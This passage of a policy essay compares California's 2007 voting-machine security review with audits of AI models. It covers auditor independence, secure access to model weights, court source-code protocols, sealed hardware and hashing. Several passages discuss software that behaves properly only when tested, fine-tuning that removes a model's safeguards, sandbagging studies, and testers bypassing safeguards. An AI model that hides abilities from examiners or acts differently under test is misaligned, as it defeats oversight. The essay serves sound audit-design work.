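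Testing the machines before the election would not have caught the virus. Sequoia's machines had a test mode, and the software stored a value showing whether it was on. The virus read that value and behaved properly during the test, much as Volkswagen's engine software did. Sequoia, though, had created the signal for an innocent reason, and an attacker could exploit it. Balzarotti and colleagues found the same weakness in a system made by ES&S, and reported that one supplier firmly believed its test could detect malicious code.

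One of the passwords in Diebold's system was "diebold". Its touchscreens stored votes in the order people cast them, each with the time, so an official who had noted when each person voted could work out how they had voted. Diebold's code for reading memory cards also contained buffer overflows. A single infected card could take over a county's computers on election night, and those computers could infect every polling-place machine before the next election.

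Hart's voting machines accepted instructions, including one to replace their software, from any computer that connected in the right way, without checking that the computer belonged to the county. Hart also protected its memory cards with one secret key for a whole county and stored the key insecurely in the polling-place machines, so a person who broke into one machine could forge results for all of them. *Source Code Review of the Hart InterCivic Voting System* (Inguva, Rescorla and colleagues, 2007) describes another attack that would spread from one machine to the rest of the county. The reviewers tested some of its steps but ran out of time to try the whole attack.

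Most of these were elementary mistakes. Blaze, who led the Sequoia code team, wrote in *California voting systems code review now released* (2007) that he was struck by their "utter banality" and could not explain how the systems had passed certification.

### Why federal testing had missed the flaws

The voting-machine companies chose and paid private laboratories to test their products against federal standards, and the laboratories' reports were generally secret. Two laboratories, Wyle and CIBER, had tested Diebold's system. Hoke and Kettyle found Wyle's hardware and firmware reports reasonably thorough. CIBER's 16 pages on the software and the required documents did not give enough detail about its methods or results for a reader to judge its conclusion.

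Payment by the supplier can't be the whole explanation, since the more thorough laboratory was paid the same way. The standards were also at fault. Balzarotti and colleagues note that the standards were not designed around security, and that a checklist can confirm that a safeguard exists without showing that it works. For example, a programmer can prevent a buffer overflow by comparing the length of the incoming data with the space available. In some places, the voting mach ​ines' programmers had compared the length of the data with itself, so the check always passed.

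Certification made flaws in voting machine software harder to fix. Suppliers had to repeat the lengthy process whenever they changed their software, so they were slow to release corrections. A regulator that required a full new examination after every change to an AI model would give developers the same reason to delay safety fixes.

### The objection that the tests were unrealistic

According to ABC News' *E-Voting OK With New Security*, Sequoia called the review "a helpful theoretical exercise" but considered its procedures unrealistic. Diebold had similar concerns. David Beirne, director of the suppliers' trade association, objected in the story reprinted by kimalex that the researchers had unrestricted access to the machines. County officials argued that locks, seals and rules about who handles the equipment would stop a real attacker.

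In the review, the red teams were to make no assumptions about protective measures that suppliers, counties or the state might have adopted, according to Bishop's *Overview of Red Team Reports* (2007). Blaze and colleagues did not study county procedures either, and wrote that the practical danger depended heavily on them. The review therefore showed that a person with access could change a result, but not that anyone had or that doing so would be easy in a well-run county.

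The researchers answered that procedures cannot be the only defence. Counties often delivered machines a week or more before an election and left them in places such as school gyms or an official's garage. Poll workers had little technical training. When the researchers reported one attack, a supplier replied that it could not happen because it would break the rules, but someone trying to steal an election would be willing to break them. Although the researchers had unfettered access, Blaze and colleagues thought that a sophisticated attacker could probably repeat their attacks without the source code.

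The document review gives another reason to doubt the suppliers' argument. Diebold had given CIBER a set of security rules that it said counties would have to follow, but the manuals it gave the counties contained much weaker rules. Even an official who followed the manual would not have used the machines under the conditions in which CIBER had approved them.

An AI developer can make a similar objection when an examiner tests a model without its safety filters. The examiner can answer it by reporting one result for the model alone, which shows how much depends on the filters, and another for the complete product, which shows how well the filters work. California's voting machine review produced only the first kind of result, because nobody asked the researchers to test a county's actual arrangements.

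### Conditional approval, and the cost of delivering late

Bowen announced her decisions on August 3, minutes before the legal deadline, according to EFF. She withdrew approval from all three systems and immediately restored it with conditions. On election day, each polling place could have only one Diebold or Sequoia touchscreen, mainly for voters with disabilities, and officials had to count all of its votes by hand from the paper record. She set lighter conditions for Hart's electronic voting machines. Counties had to reinstall the software on every system and could not connect any of them to a modem or wireless network.

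These conditions suited the findings. The researchers thought the systems needed redesigning from the ground up, which nobody could do by February, so Bowen made the results depend less on the software. She could restrict touchscreens because at least two-thirds of the state's voters had used paper ballots in the previous election. But some counties had spent federal money on machines they could now use only with significant restrictions or not at all, according to a state audit reported in IVN's *California Auditor Finds Millions In State Funds Wasted* (2013).

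ES&S finished submitting its InkaVote Plus system too late for it to be tested. The system helped Los Angeles County meet federal rules on access for voters with disabilities. The California Secretary of State's *Conditional Approval of Election Systems and Software Inka Vote Plus* records that the company ignored or missed the original thirty-day deadline, a second deadline of May 11, and two further demands in June. It agreed to take part on June 25 and delivered the last items the next day.

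Bowen withdrew approval because the company had prevented the review. Schneier had complained that suppliers faced no penalty for refusing to cooperate, and he added news of the decision to his article the next day. But the decision also threatened Los Angeles County, which had done nothing wrong. Its registrar, Conny McCormack, said the system was essential to holding an election that met federal requirements, according to Election Updates' *County's electronic voting system is in jeopardy*. A spokeswoman for Bowen promised to make sure the county had something it could use.

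The University of California's contract no longer covered the work, so Bowen hired a private firm, Freeman, Craft & McGregor, which brought in the security company atsec. Their testers removed the machine's tamper-proof seals with household chemicals and simple tools, without leaving any damage, and opened a lock with a common office item. They also decrypted the disc that set up the machines and used it to turn off the warning voters get when they choose too many candidates.

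On January 2, 2008, about a month before the primary, Bowen reapproved the system for limited use. Los Angeles could use it to print ballots for people who needed the audio equipment and to warn voters about mistakes, but not to count votes. ES&S had delayed the inspection by several months, but the state still inspected the system and published its flaws, as it had for the other vendors' systems.

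### What the state published

The source-code teams wrote public reports and put details such as file names, function names and line numbers in confidential annexes. A reader of the public Sequoia report can learn that a poll worker with access to a results cartridge could change the votes on it, but not exactly where the weakness is in the code. Wagner also disguised the extra letters in the password example.

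The California Secretary of State also published the contract, the red teams' test protocol, the security plans and the reviewers' professional qualifications. The public could therefore judge the reviewers and their methods, while the suppliers' code stayed secret. The reviewers had signed non-disclosure agreements, and when the Sequoia code team finished, it destroyed all the proprietary material it held.

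Publication still carried some risk, because counties would use the same machines six months later and an attacker had time to study the reports. But the public and other states that used the machines needed to know about the flaws, and the suppliers had a history of insisting there was no problem. On balance, the division between report and annex was good.

A public report with a confidential annex would suit AI models too. The report could state that examiners bypassed a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons, how long this took and how much help the model then gave. The annex would contain the prompts that worked. The White House has kept its testing framework secret and has not published even the kind of basic information about testers and methods that California did.

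### Ohio and New Jersey

Ohio commissioned a similar study, EVEREST, which reported in December 2007. Several of the California researchers took part. Balzarotti and colleagues, who had attacked Sequoia's system in California, examined the ES&S system and again built a virus that could spread through a county. The ES&S software recognised special "factory" tokens that could bypass passwords and erase election records. EVEREST recommended that Ohio withdraw approval from the systems, whereas Bowen had the authority to withdraw approval herself in California and had already done so.

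The two studies shared people and methods, so they are not independent evidence. But they examined different systems from different companies and found the same kinds of mistake, which makes it hard to blame the mistakes on one bad supplier.

In New Jersey, researchers got access through a lawsuit against the state over its use of Sequoia's AVC Advantage machines. In 2008 a judge let Andrew Appel of Princeton University and five colleagues study the hardware and source code for a month. They found that someone could replace the machine's software by swapping one chip, which took them seven minutes. The court's order protected Sequoia's trade secrets but allowed the researchers to publish almost everything they learned.

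The New Jersey team had to work for one side in a lawsuit, so the state could portray its findings as advocacy. The team also had no say over what happened next, and in 2010 the judge ordered better security but let the state keep the machines. The California review had more effect because the official who received the report also decided which machines counties could use.

California still requires outside security tests before it approves a voting system. In 2026 SLI Compliance, a private laboratory, tested a new version of Los Angeles County's system, and the state made the laboratory's 34-page *Security and Telecommunications Test Report* (2026) public. Routine tests like this have replaced the one-off effort of 2007, when 42 people worked on three systems at once.

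### How many people an AI examination needs

Government examiners of AI models have much larger budgets than Bowen's review did, though they also have more to do. In 2025 the UK AISI had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff that year, but besides testing models they had other jobs, such as writing guidance and supporting European AI companies. In the United States, Congress gave $10 million for 2024 to the body that later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Bowen's review would have cost almost a fifth of that.

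Even high government salaries don't solve the recruitment problem. The UK AISI advertised technical jobs in 2025 at up to about £145,000, which is generous for the British civil service but well below what leading AI companies pay for the same skills. The AI Office buys in some of its expertise, and in 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It can also consult its scientific panel of up to 60 experts.

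The California review lasted seven weeks. If all 42 researchers had worked full-time, they would have spent 294 person-weeks, or 98 on each system. Apollo Research and UK AISI had a week or less for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a team of ten could have spent at most ten person-weeks. The blue team in Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game had the equivalent of six person-weeks for five models.

These figures are not directly comparable, because AI examiners can hand much of their work to an AI agent, as in AuditBench, while voting machine reviews included physical tasks, such as prying off seals, that nobody could have automated. But people auditing AI models still have to decide what to test, build a realistic environment and work out whether a strange result is a real danger or a fault in the test.

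A bigger difference is that new AI models come out more often. A county may use the same voting system for ten years, while UK AISI was testing Mythos 5 in July 2026 and had reported on Mythos 5.2 by early December. An examiner who assembled a new team for each model, wrote a contract and spent a week setting up computers, as the Sequoia team did, would often finish after the next version had come out. AI audits need a permanent team that keeps its tools working between models.

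### Government staff, universities or private auditors

Permanent government staff are best suited to the routine work. They can hold security clearances, apply what they learned from one company's model to the next, and start without negotiating a contract. But they may still test badly. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) points out that the US standards agency tested facial recognition for years without measuring whether it worked equally well for different groups. The agency began measuring this only after outside researchers had shown that some products worked worse for some groups than for others.

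University researchers are useful reviewers because they can ask questions that officials have not thought of, and publishing the problems they find helps their careers. California's 2007 review showed that a state can quickly assemble a very strong academic team, but it is less clear that a regulator could do this several times a year. The review took place mostly during the summer, and Blaze recalls that his group was working around the clock by the end. Many AI researchers also depend on AI companies for funding, computing power or their next job, so a university job does not prove that a reviewer is independent.

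Private auditors can offer a permanent, specialised team without civil-service pay limits, but they need to please whoever hires them. Raji and colleagues describe a two-year randomised trial of environmental audits in which auditors reported more accurately when a common fund paid them than when the audited firm did. They also cite evidence that car owners who can choose their own inspector tend to choose a lenient one.

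AI companies have already bought audits with similar weaknesses. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned an audit that covered the documents for only one of its assessments and did not independently test its data or models. Pymetrics, another hiring-software company, helped decide which questions its auditors would ask. Raji and colleagues argue that an audit can be little better than a company's own review if the company selects the auditor, pays for the work and controls its scope.

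The voting cases suggest that private firms can do good work under better terms. CIBER, working for the supplier, produced 16 uninformative pages, while Freeman, Craft & McGregor, working for the state, found serious flaws in the ES&S system. This is consistent with the trial, but it is only one comparison, between different firms reviewing different products, and the second firm had the advantage of reading the university teams' reports first.

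California also made suppliers pay for later examinations without letting them choose the examiners. Before testing began, a supplier had to deposit the expected cost, about $350,000 to $375,000, in an account held for the state. An AI regulator could charge developers the same way and select the auditor itself, as the European Commission already selects outside experts for compulsory evaluations.

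Auditors can also become less independent over time. An analysis of nearly 17,000 factory and supplier audits, cited by Raji and colleagues, found that auditors were more lenient with sites they had inspected before. Changing auditors regularly might help, but the evidence is mixed, because a new auditor has to learn the company's systems.

This trade-off will be greatest for the embedded evaluators that the European Commission is considering. They would understand the models far better than a team that visits for a week, but they would also get to know the people whose work they might have to criticise. The Commission could reduce the risk by paying the evaluators itself, replacing a few at a time so that the team keeps its knowledge, and barring them from working for the company for a year or two afterwards.

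## Giving examiners access without leaking the model weights

The team that reviewed Sequoia's voting software held the company's source code for six weeks and then destroyed its copy. Leaking an AI model's weights could do far more damage than leaking that code. But weights are so large that a provider can make them very hard to copy out of its systems, and an examiner can do nearly all of the work without a copy.

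### What a leak would cost

In June 2009 Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer who was leaving Goldman Sachs, uploaded more than 500,000 lines of the bank's high-frequency trading code to a server in Germany. A rival with code like that could copy the bank's methods or trade against them. The bank would bear most of the loss and could limit it by changing its strategy, which trading firms have to do occasionally anyway.

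A leak of voting software mostly harms the public, since an attacker can search the code for flaws before an election. Officials can respond by updating the software or, as Bowen did in California, by relying more on paper records.

If model weights leaked, the developer would lose what it had spent on training, and the public would lose the protection of the filters and account checks that run on the developer's servers, because a thief would run the model without them. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't solve this, since a thief can retrain it. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which further training on a few harmful examples removed almost all of a model's safeguards. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues did this to a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

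Once a copy of a model's weights leaks, nobody can recall it. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan, and Meta's takedown requests didn't stop them from spreading. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model. Both leaks started with outsiders who were allowed to have a copy, which is a good reason not to give examiners one.

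### Why size protects weights but not code

A program of a few megabytes fits in an email. A large model doesn't, as a simple calculation shows for a connection that carries one megabit (a million bits) a second:

```
program: 4 megabytes                 = 32 million bits
         32 million / 1 million      = 32 seconds

model:   1 trillion weights × 1 byte = 1 terabyte = 8 trillion bits
         8 trillion / 1 million      = 8 million seconds, or about 93 days
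```

Suppose a provider limits all the data leaving an audit computer to one megabit a second. An examiner who only reads the model's answers won't notice the limit, because the connection can still carry about 20,000 words of text a second. But a thief copying a terabyte of model weights would have to send data at full speed for three months without raising suspicion. At one gigabit a second, a common speed for an office network, the same theft would take a little over two hours.

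*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) recommends limiting outbound data during remote evaluations, because this makes large thefts slow and easier to detect even if an intruder gets in. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun limiting the data leaving the systems that hold its weights.

The limit has weaknesses. A thief could round each weight to half a byte, which makes the model slightly worse but cuts the time to 46 days. A terabyte also fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail, so the limit is useless if people can bring in storage devices. Nor does it protect small secrets, since a thief could copy out the training code, the developer's notes on its methods or the list of prompts that defeat the model's safeguards in seconds.

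A limit on outgoing data also affects how examiners work. If a model has 100 layers and each produces 10,000 two-byte activations for every piece of text, the activations take up two megabytes per piece. For a conversation of 1,000 pieces, they would total two gigabytes and take almost four and a half hours to send. An examiner should therefore run probes on a computer next to the model and send out only the scores.

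### How American courts protect source code

Small secrets need a different kind of protection, which American courts have long provided in patent cases, where one company's experts often have to read a competitor's source code. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's template, the *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents*, starts with the choice of expert and excludes anyone who has worked for either side or its competitors. The side hiring the expert must disclose who has paid them for work in their field over the past five years, and the other side has 14 days to object. If the dispute reaches the judge, the objecting company must prove that the risk of harm outweighs the need for that expert.

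The expert reads the code in a secured room, on a computer with no network connection, and can't copy it to another device. They can request printouts of limited portions for court documents, but not just because paper is easier to read. The side that hired the expert keeps a record of everyone who has inspected the code.

An optional clause bars anyone who has seen the code from helping to write or amend patents in the same field until two years after the case ends. Without it, an expert who had read a competitor's unreleased design could draft a patent covering that design. A similar rule could bar AI examiners from working on a rival's training methods for a year or two.

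The US District Court for the District of Delaware has stricter rules for cases where the two sides can't agree on their own terms. Its *Default Standard for Access to Source Code* requires an independent escrow agent to keep the computer holding the code. Only two outside lawyers and two experts from the requesting side may use it, and they can't print anything without the owner's agreement or a court order. The judge can also require the owner to supply the tools and instructions for rebuilding the program, which Lafon Ellis's experts lacked when they examined TrueAllele.

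These rules make it hard to take a useful amount of code and fairly easy to work out who could have taken it. That is probably adequate for a program with hundreds of thousands of lines, but less adequate for a training method that an expert could remember and describe in a paragraph.

### What courts have made AI companies open

Copyright lawsuits have brought these reading rooms to AI companies. In the autumn of 2024, OpenAI agreed to let representatives of several authors view its training data on a locked-down computer at its San Francisco headquarters. Futurism describes this as the first time OpenAI had let an outside party view that data. A magistrate judge adopted the arrangement, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024).

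Another group of authors was suing OpenAI and Microsoft in New York. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Proposed Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (2025) sets out the source-code terms the parties had agreed to. Each side could use up to three outside experts and print no more than 50 consecutive pages. Experts could type their notes, whereas Cybergenetics had insisted on handwriting. Notes could include function names but no lines of code. The review computer had to be about as powerful as the ones the company's own programmers used.

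Training data needs different rules from code, because nobody reads a huge dataset in full. The *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025), approved by a magistrate judge in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, sets terms for inspecting the data that Microsoft used to train OpenAI's models further. The publishers' experts may bring their own search software if Microsoft approves it. If they give notice, Microsoft must try to let their searches run continuously for several days. They can't copy the data into their notes, but they can write down statistics such as the number of matches. An AI examiner could work under nearly the same terms, running tests inside the inspection room and taking away the scores.

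Judges have sometimes ordered companies to hand over material rather than only show it in a reading room. In January 2025, a California judge ordered OpenAI to give authors' lawyers a complete dataset used to train GPT-4, according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025). OpenAI had offered only its documents longer than 20,000 words and warned that the full set would end up on a less secure system. The judge accepted that the risk was real and required the two sides to agree on a security protocol, which they filed under seal.

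Courts have denied or limited other requests. In a case against Meta, the judge let authors have the data used for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. But he denied two other categories of request, according to eDiscovery Today's *Request for AI Training Data* (2025). Debevoise reports that he thought producing the raw data would be too burdensome because of its size. In September 2025, a federal judge in California upheld limits on another request for training datasets because courts regularly limit requests that go beyond the accusations in the lawsuit, according to Mealey's *Judge Affirms Limits On Dataset Discovery In AI Copyright Fight* (2025).

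The clearest refusal came in an antitrust case that Elon Musk's companies X and xAI brought against Apple and OpenAI over the deal that put ChatGPT into the iPhone. X and xAI asked for OpenAI's source code to help show that Apple could have included their chatbot, Grok. OpenAI had already handed over technical descriptions of the relevant connections, and it offered not to argue that its source code made including Grok infeasible. In January 2026 the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas (2026) refused the request. Magistrate Judge Hal Ray found the code irrelevant and said that even if it were relevant, X and xAI would first have to seek the information in less sensitive material.

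Ray's second reason is also a good rule for AI audits. An examiner who asks for activations should be able to explain why queries and documents can't answer the question. Examiners can often do this, for example when a model may be hiding an ability, but the provider also learns from the explanation which measurements to prepare.

Courts have been more willing to order disclosure of usage records. In January 2026 a judge upheld orders for OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed (Data Privacy and Security Insider, *When Chats Become Evidence*, 2026). In March a magistrate judge ordered the company to produce 88 million more output logs (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). An examiner would need records like these to compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use.

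None of these orders gives a plaintiff a copy of the weights. When the New York Times wanted to inspect OpenAI's models, the two sides argued over queries. OpenAI capped them and wanted to charge retail prices beyond the cap, according to Best of AI's *OpenAI accused of trying to profit off AI model inspection in court* (2024). A regulator should settle the number of queries and who pays for them before an audit begins, so that the company can't limit the audit by what it charges.

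### Four ways to host an AI audit

An examiner can visit the provider, bring the model to a government facility, work remotely, or use computing equipment that hides each side's secrets from the other.

| Option | What it allows | What it exposes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit to the provider | Any test, including further training, and conversations with staff | The examiner may remember secrets; the provider may see the tests | Travel, supervision and the provider's computers |
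| Government facility | Any test, out of the provider's sight | A full copy of the weights outside the provider's control | A guarded site with enough computers to run the model |
| Remote queries that return internal measurements | Whatever the connection supports, possibly including probes and further training | Measurements that may reveal the model's design; the provider may see the tests | Building and maintaining a special connection |
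| Isolated or encrypted computing | Tests written in advance, with results in an agreed form | Very little to either side, if the hardware is secure | Slower work, and little chance to follow up a strange result |

Tlaie and Farrell would prefer examiners to visit the provider but consider this unfeasible for now, because governments may suspect foreign inspectors of spying and no international body exists to settle the terms. That is too pessimistic for examiners from the provider's own country, since OpenAI has agreed to let its opponents' representatives into its headquarters. The problem is more serious for the European Commission, whose examiners would often need to visit American companies. Nuclear inspectors do cross borders, and Casper and colleagues count more than 300 of them from about 80 countries, but they work under treaties that don't exist for AI.

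Running the model in a government facility keeps the provider from watching the examiners, but it requires a second copy of the weights. Companies will accept that under some conditions. In 2025 OpenAI installed one of its models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. The laboratory wanted the model for research, not for an audit, and few regulators have a supercomputer or guards.

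Government testers mostly work remotely. In September 2025 Anthropic described giving UK AISI and its American counterpart several versions of its safeguards, some of them switched off, along with internal documents and its filters' scores for each message. The testers found a way around the safeguards serious enough that Anthropic redesigned part of them. They did this without the weights, but filter scores reveal much less about a model than its activations do.

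Deeper measurements can reveal the weights. Suppose a connection returns an activation of 2.0 and also the product of that activation and a weight, which is 0.6. The examiner can divide 0.6 by 2.0 to get the weight, 0.3. Casper and colleagues warn that such products might let someone reconstruct a model. They suggest letting the developer object to a particular request and have someone else decide.

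Even word probabilities can reveal a model's width, a detail that companies often keep secret. A model produces its scores for the next word by multiplying a short list of internal numbers by a fixed table of weights, and the width is the length of that list. If the list has 5,000 entries, an outsider can collect many sets of scores and find that only 5,000 of them are independent and the rest are combinations of those. Charnock and colleagues cite this kind of attack as a risk of grey-box access.

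The limit on outgoing data also helps here. To reconstruct a trillion weights exactly, a thief needs roughly a terabyte of measurements, so this route is about as slow as copying the file. But the limit can't hide a model's width or prevent someone from training a rough imitation on its answers.

Casper and colleagues describe another arrangement that needs less trust. The provider gives the examiners a mock model with the same structure, which they can freely take apart while writing their tests. The provider then runs the finished tests on the real model. The drawback is that the provider sees the tests.

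### Computing that hides each side's secrets

A trusted execution environment is a sealed area inside a computer chip. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) explains that it should release no information about a program while the program runs, and should run the program exactly as written, even if someone has compromised the machine's owner. *Attestable Audits* (2025) uses one for AI evaluations and tests it on a version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The audit works like this:

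1. The sealed area starts from a known program and creates an encryption key.
2. The provider encrypts its model with that key, and the examiner encrypts the tests.
3. The hardware decrypts both inside the sealed area and runs the tests on the model.
4. One overall result comes out, with a signed certificate that ties it to that model and those tests.

The examiner can question the model without seeing its weights or revealing the questions to the provider. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a similar design for scoring grant applications, in which even the cloud company can't see the data.

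A single overall result is too small to contain the model's weights, so it is safe to release, but it makes investigation difficult. If a model scores 62%, the examiner can't read the failed answers to find out whether the model lacked the ability, refused or misunderstood the question. The examiner could ask for more output, but the provider must agree to every addition, and each one weakens the protection.

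These methods also have practical limits. Sealed environments generally can't make internet requests, so an examiner who wants to test an agent that browses the web would have to build an imitation of the web inside. Charnock and colleagues note that everyone involved has to be online at the same time. The audit in *Attestable Audits* can only run on smaller models, so the provider must still show that the result holds for the full one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that the largest models run on many chips at once, so a trusted result from one chip may not be enough for an auditor.

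In March 2025 Tlaie and Farrell thought that sealed hardware environments were the most promising technical option but didn't know whether such environments could handle models with billions of weights. That doubt weakened in November 2025, when Google launched a service that runs its Gemini models in sealed hardware to protect users' data. For an audit, the hardware must also protect the model from the examiner.

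Sealed environments are less secure than their makers hoped. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small company used a device that cost less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's latest versions. They needed physical access to the machine, which an audit's host always has. A sealed environment is a good defence against hackers on the internet, but the two sides still need a host they both trust not to cheat. Computing on data that stays encrypted throughout would avoid this weakness, but Tlaie and Farrell consider that technique far from ready for modern language models.

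For now, isolated computing suits a regulator that wants to put a fixed set of secret questions to every model. It is a poor substitute for a visit when the examiner doesn't yet know what to look for.

### How secure the weights are already

An audit adds to the risk of weights being stolen only if it is less secure than the provider's own systems or creates another copy to steal. In 2024, RAND, an American research organisation, published a five-level scale for comparing the security of weights. Each level is meant to stop a stronger kind of attacker than the one below it. Tlaie and Farrell classify threats to remote audits by the same kinds of attacker.

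| Security level | The strongest attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs who try whatever is easy |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for an opportunity |
| 3 | Criminal organisations, and insiders at the company |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable intelligence services |
| 5 | Those services' highest-priority operations, with ample resources |

RAND thought that the fifth level would take years to reach and would need the government's help.

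Developers' statements about their security don't match RAND's levels exactly. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said its security should stop criminal groups and most employees from stealing the weights. It excluded sophisticated insiders and state programmes aimed specifically at the company. That is close to level 3 but may fall short, because level 3 includes insiders. In August 2025 xAI said its security could stop a motivated attacker who didn't work for a state. Neither company claimed it could keep out a determined intelligence service.

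Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 recommends RAND's level 2 for a model that could significantly help someone build a biological weapon, and level 4 for one that could automate AI research. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to protect their weights against insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state, which is roughly level 3.

If a provider's own systems can't keep out a foreign intelligence service, a classified government laboratory might be a safer place to hold the weights during an audit than the company's data centre. An ordinary government office almost certainly would not be. It would be reasonable for a provider to ask that any site holding a copy be at least as secure as the provider claims its own systems are, and for the regulator to ask for proof of that claim.

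### Whether governments can keep a secret

Breaches at other government bodies support Giancarlo's worry that hackers would steal trading code from the CFTC. In 2016 hackers broke into the filing system of the SEC, the stock market regulator, and took companies' unpublished earnings reports. Traders made more than $4 million using them. In 2025 the office that supervises America's national banks told Congress that intruders had had access for more than a year and had read its officials' emails, some of which contained sensitive details about the condition of banks. That summer the federal courts, whose protective orders depend on secrecy, acknowledged attacks on their own filing system.

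The closest comparison to a leak of weights comes from the National Security Agency. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that the agency had apparently developed. A month later, attackers used one of them to spread WannaCry, a program that locked hundreds of thousands of computers and disrupted British hospitals. The NSA is much better at security than most regulators, yet it lost tools that strangers could use immediately and that it could not get back.

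Leaks can also come from people with authorized access. On January 7, 2021, officials in Coffee County, Georgia, let a data firm into the county's election office. The firm was working for allies of Donald Trump who were looking for evidence of fraud in the 2020 election. Its staff copied the voting software used statewide and uploaded it to a file-sharing site, where people in other parts of the country downloaded it. Georgia replaced the county's equipment in 2022, but counties across the state kept using the same software through the 2024 election.

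A formal inspection of the same voting system went much better. In a lawsuit over the security of Georgia's elections, a judge let the computer scientist Alex Halderman and a colleague study one of the machines for twelve weeks. Halderman's report on its flaws stayed sealed for almost two years, until the judge released an edited version. Halderman worked under stricter rules than the ones Coffee County's officials ignored, and someone checked that he followed them.

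This record is a strong reason not to give a regulator a permanent copy of a model, but a much weaker reason not to allow inspection. The SEC and the banking supervisor lost material stored on their own networks, and an examiner can inspect a model without storing its weights. The examiner would still hold the findings, such as prompts that defeat the model's safeguards, and should keep them on a computer with no internet connection until the provider has fixed the problem.

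Employees also take company secrets with them when they leave. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies constantly recruit researchers from each other. This argument applies mainly to training methods, which a person can remember.

### When the provider hosts the audit

If the weights stay with the provider, the examiners' questions may leak instead to the provider's staff, who run the computers. The staff could then learn what worries the examiners and prepare an explanation before anyone asks for one.

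Examiners who have to keep their work on the other side's machines can lose it even when nobody means harm, as happened in the lawsuits against OpenAI. OpenAI gave the New York Times and other publishers two virtual machines for searching its training data. On November 14, 2024, its engineers erased the publishers' programs and search results from one of them, according to a letter from the publishers' lawyers quoted in MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*. The lawyers had no reason to believe that this was deliberate. Futurism's *File Error* reports that they had spent more than 150 hours searching, and that OpenAI recovered most of the data but not the folder structure or file names. OpenAI attributed the loss to a change in settings that the publishers had requested.

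The relationship got worse in July 2026, when the Times and 16 other media organisations asked the judge to penalise OpenAI for withholding evidence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026). They accuse the company of misstating its ability to search its own training data and logs. If they are right, the dispute is a serious warning for regulators, because an examiner who doesn't know a company's systems has to rely on its staff to explain what is possible.

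Courts have partly solved this problem. eDiscovery Law's *EPL Holdings, LLC v. Apple, Inc* describes a 2013 patent case in which a judge let Apple require its opponent's reviewers to use a computer that Apple supplied, even for their notes. The terms for inspecting Microsoft's training data are fairer. Microsoft may watch the experts only from outside the room, and only to make sure nobody copies the data. It must provide a room nearby where they can talk unobserved and use the internet. The experts type their notes on a separate computer and take the notes with them each evening.

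Those terms would still be too slow for an AI audit. Experts must give five days' notice of a visit and normally submit new software seven days in advance, and Microsoft has seven business days to answer a request for copies. An examiner with less than a week of access to a model would run out of time before the first new tool was ready. A regulator should have its tools approved and installed before its access period begins, and should be allowed to add small programs of its own without asking.

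Delaware's escrow rule is the better template for the most sensitive tests. Once the provider has delivered the computer to the independent agent, nobody from the company may touch it until that stage of the case is over. Testing an AI model would take far more equipment, so sealing off part of the provider's data centre and having the agent control it may be more realistic. The provider would set the limit on outgoing data and check that it works, but would not see the test questions or the model's answers.

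The agent could also keep a sealed log, which the EU's regulation doesn't provide for. The European Commission could then switch off a provider's own logging and still have evidence of any leak.

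## Checking that the version examined is the version in use

An audit describes only the version its examiners saw. Zero Day's *Voting's Hash Problem* reports that Diebold was found in 2003 to have installed uncertified software on voting machines in four California counties. Volkswagen changed its engine software while regulators were still investigating it. An AI provider can change a model on its own servers in minutes, and its customers may not notice. A regulator therefore needs a way to check that the audited version is the one the public is using.

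### Hashes and reproducible builds

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. The string has the same length however large the file is, and the same file always produces the same string. The Texas Secretary of State's *Mastering Hash Validation* (2026), a training course for county officials, uses a standard method called SHA-256, which gives 64 characters. These are the first 16 for two words that differ by one capital letter:

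```
hello  →  2cf24dba5fb0a30e...
Hello  →  185f8db32271fe25...
```

Nobody knows a practical way to construct a file with the same SHA-256 hash as another, or to recover a large file from its hash. An AI provider can therefore give a regulator the hash of its model weights without revealing any of them. A computer that reads one gigabyte a second would need about 17 minutes to hash a terabyte.

A hash covers only the files that go into it. If the bank in the loan example lowers the limit in its settings file from 0.40 to 0.30, the hash of the program stays the same, so an examiner has to hash the settings as well. A mismatch also doesn't show how much has changed, because altering one character changes the hash as completely as rewriting the whole file.

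Examiners read the source code, but the device runs the compiled program, which is a different file with a different hash. To confirm that the program came from the code they reviewed, examiners need a reproducible build, which means that compiling that code again produces a program identical to the one on the device. This can fail for trivial reasons, such as a compiler that writes the current time into every program it produces.

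### The Huawei evaluation centre

British telephone networks used a lot of equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, and the government worried about the security risk. In November 2010, under an agreement with the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury. Huawei owned the centre, but its staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency, decided which products the staff examined.

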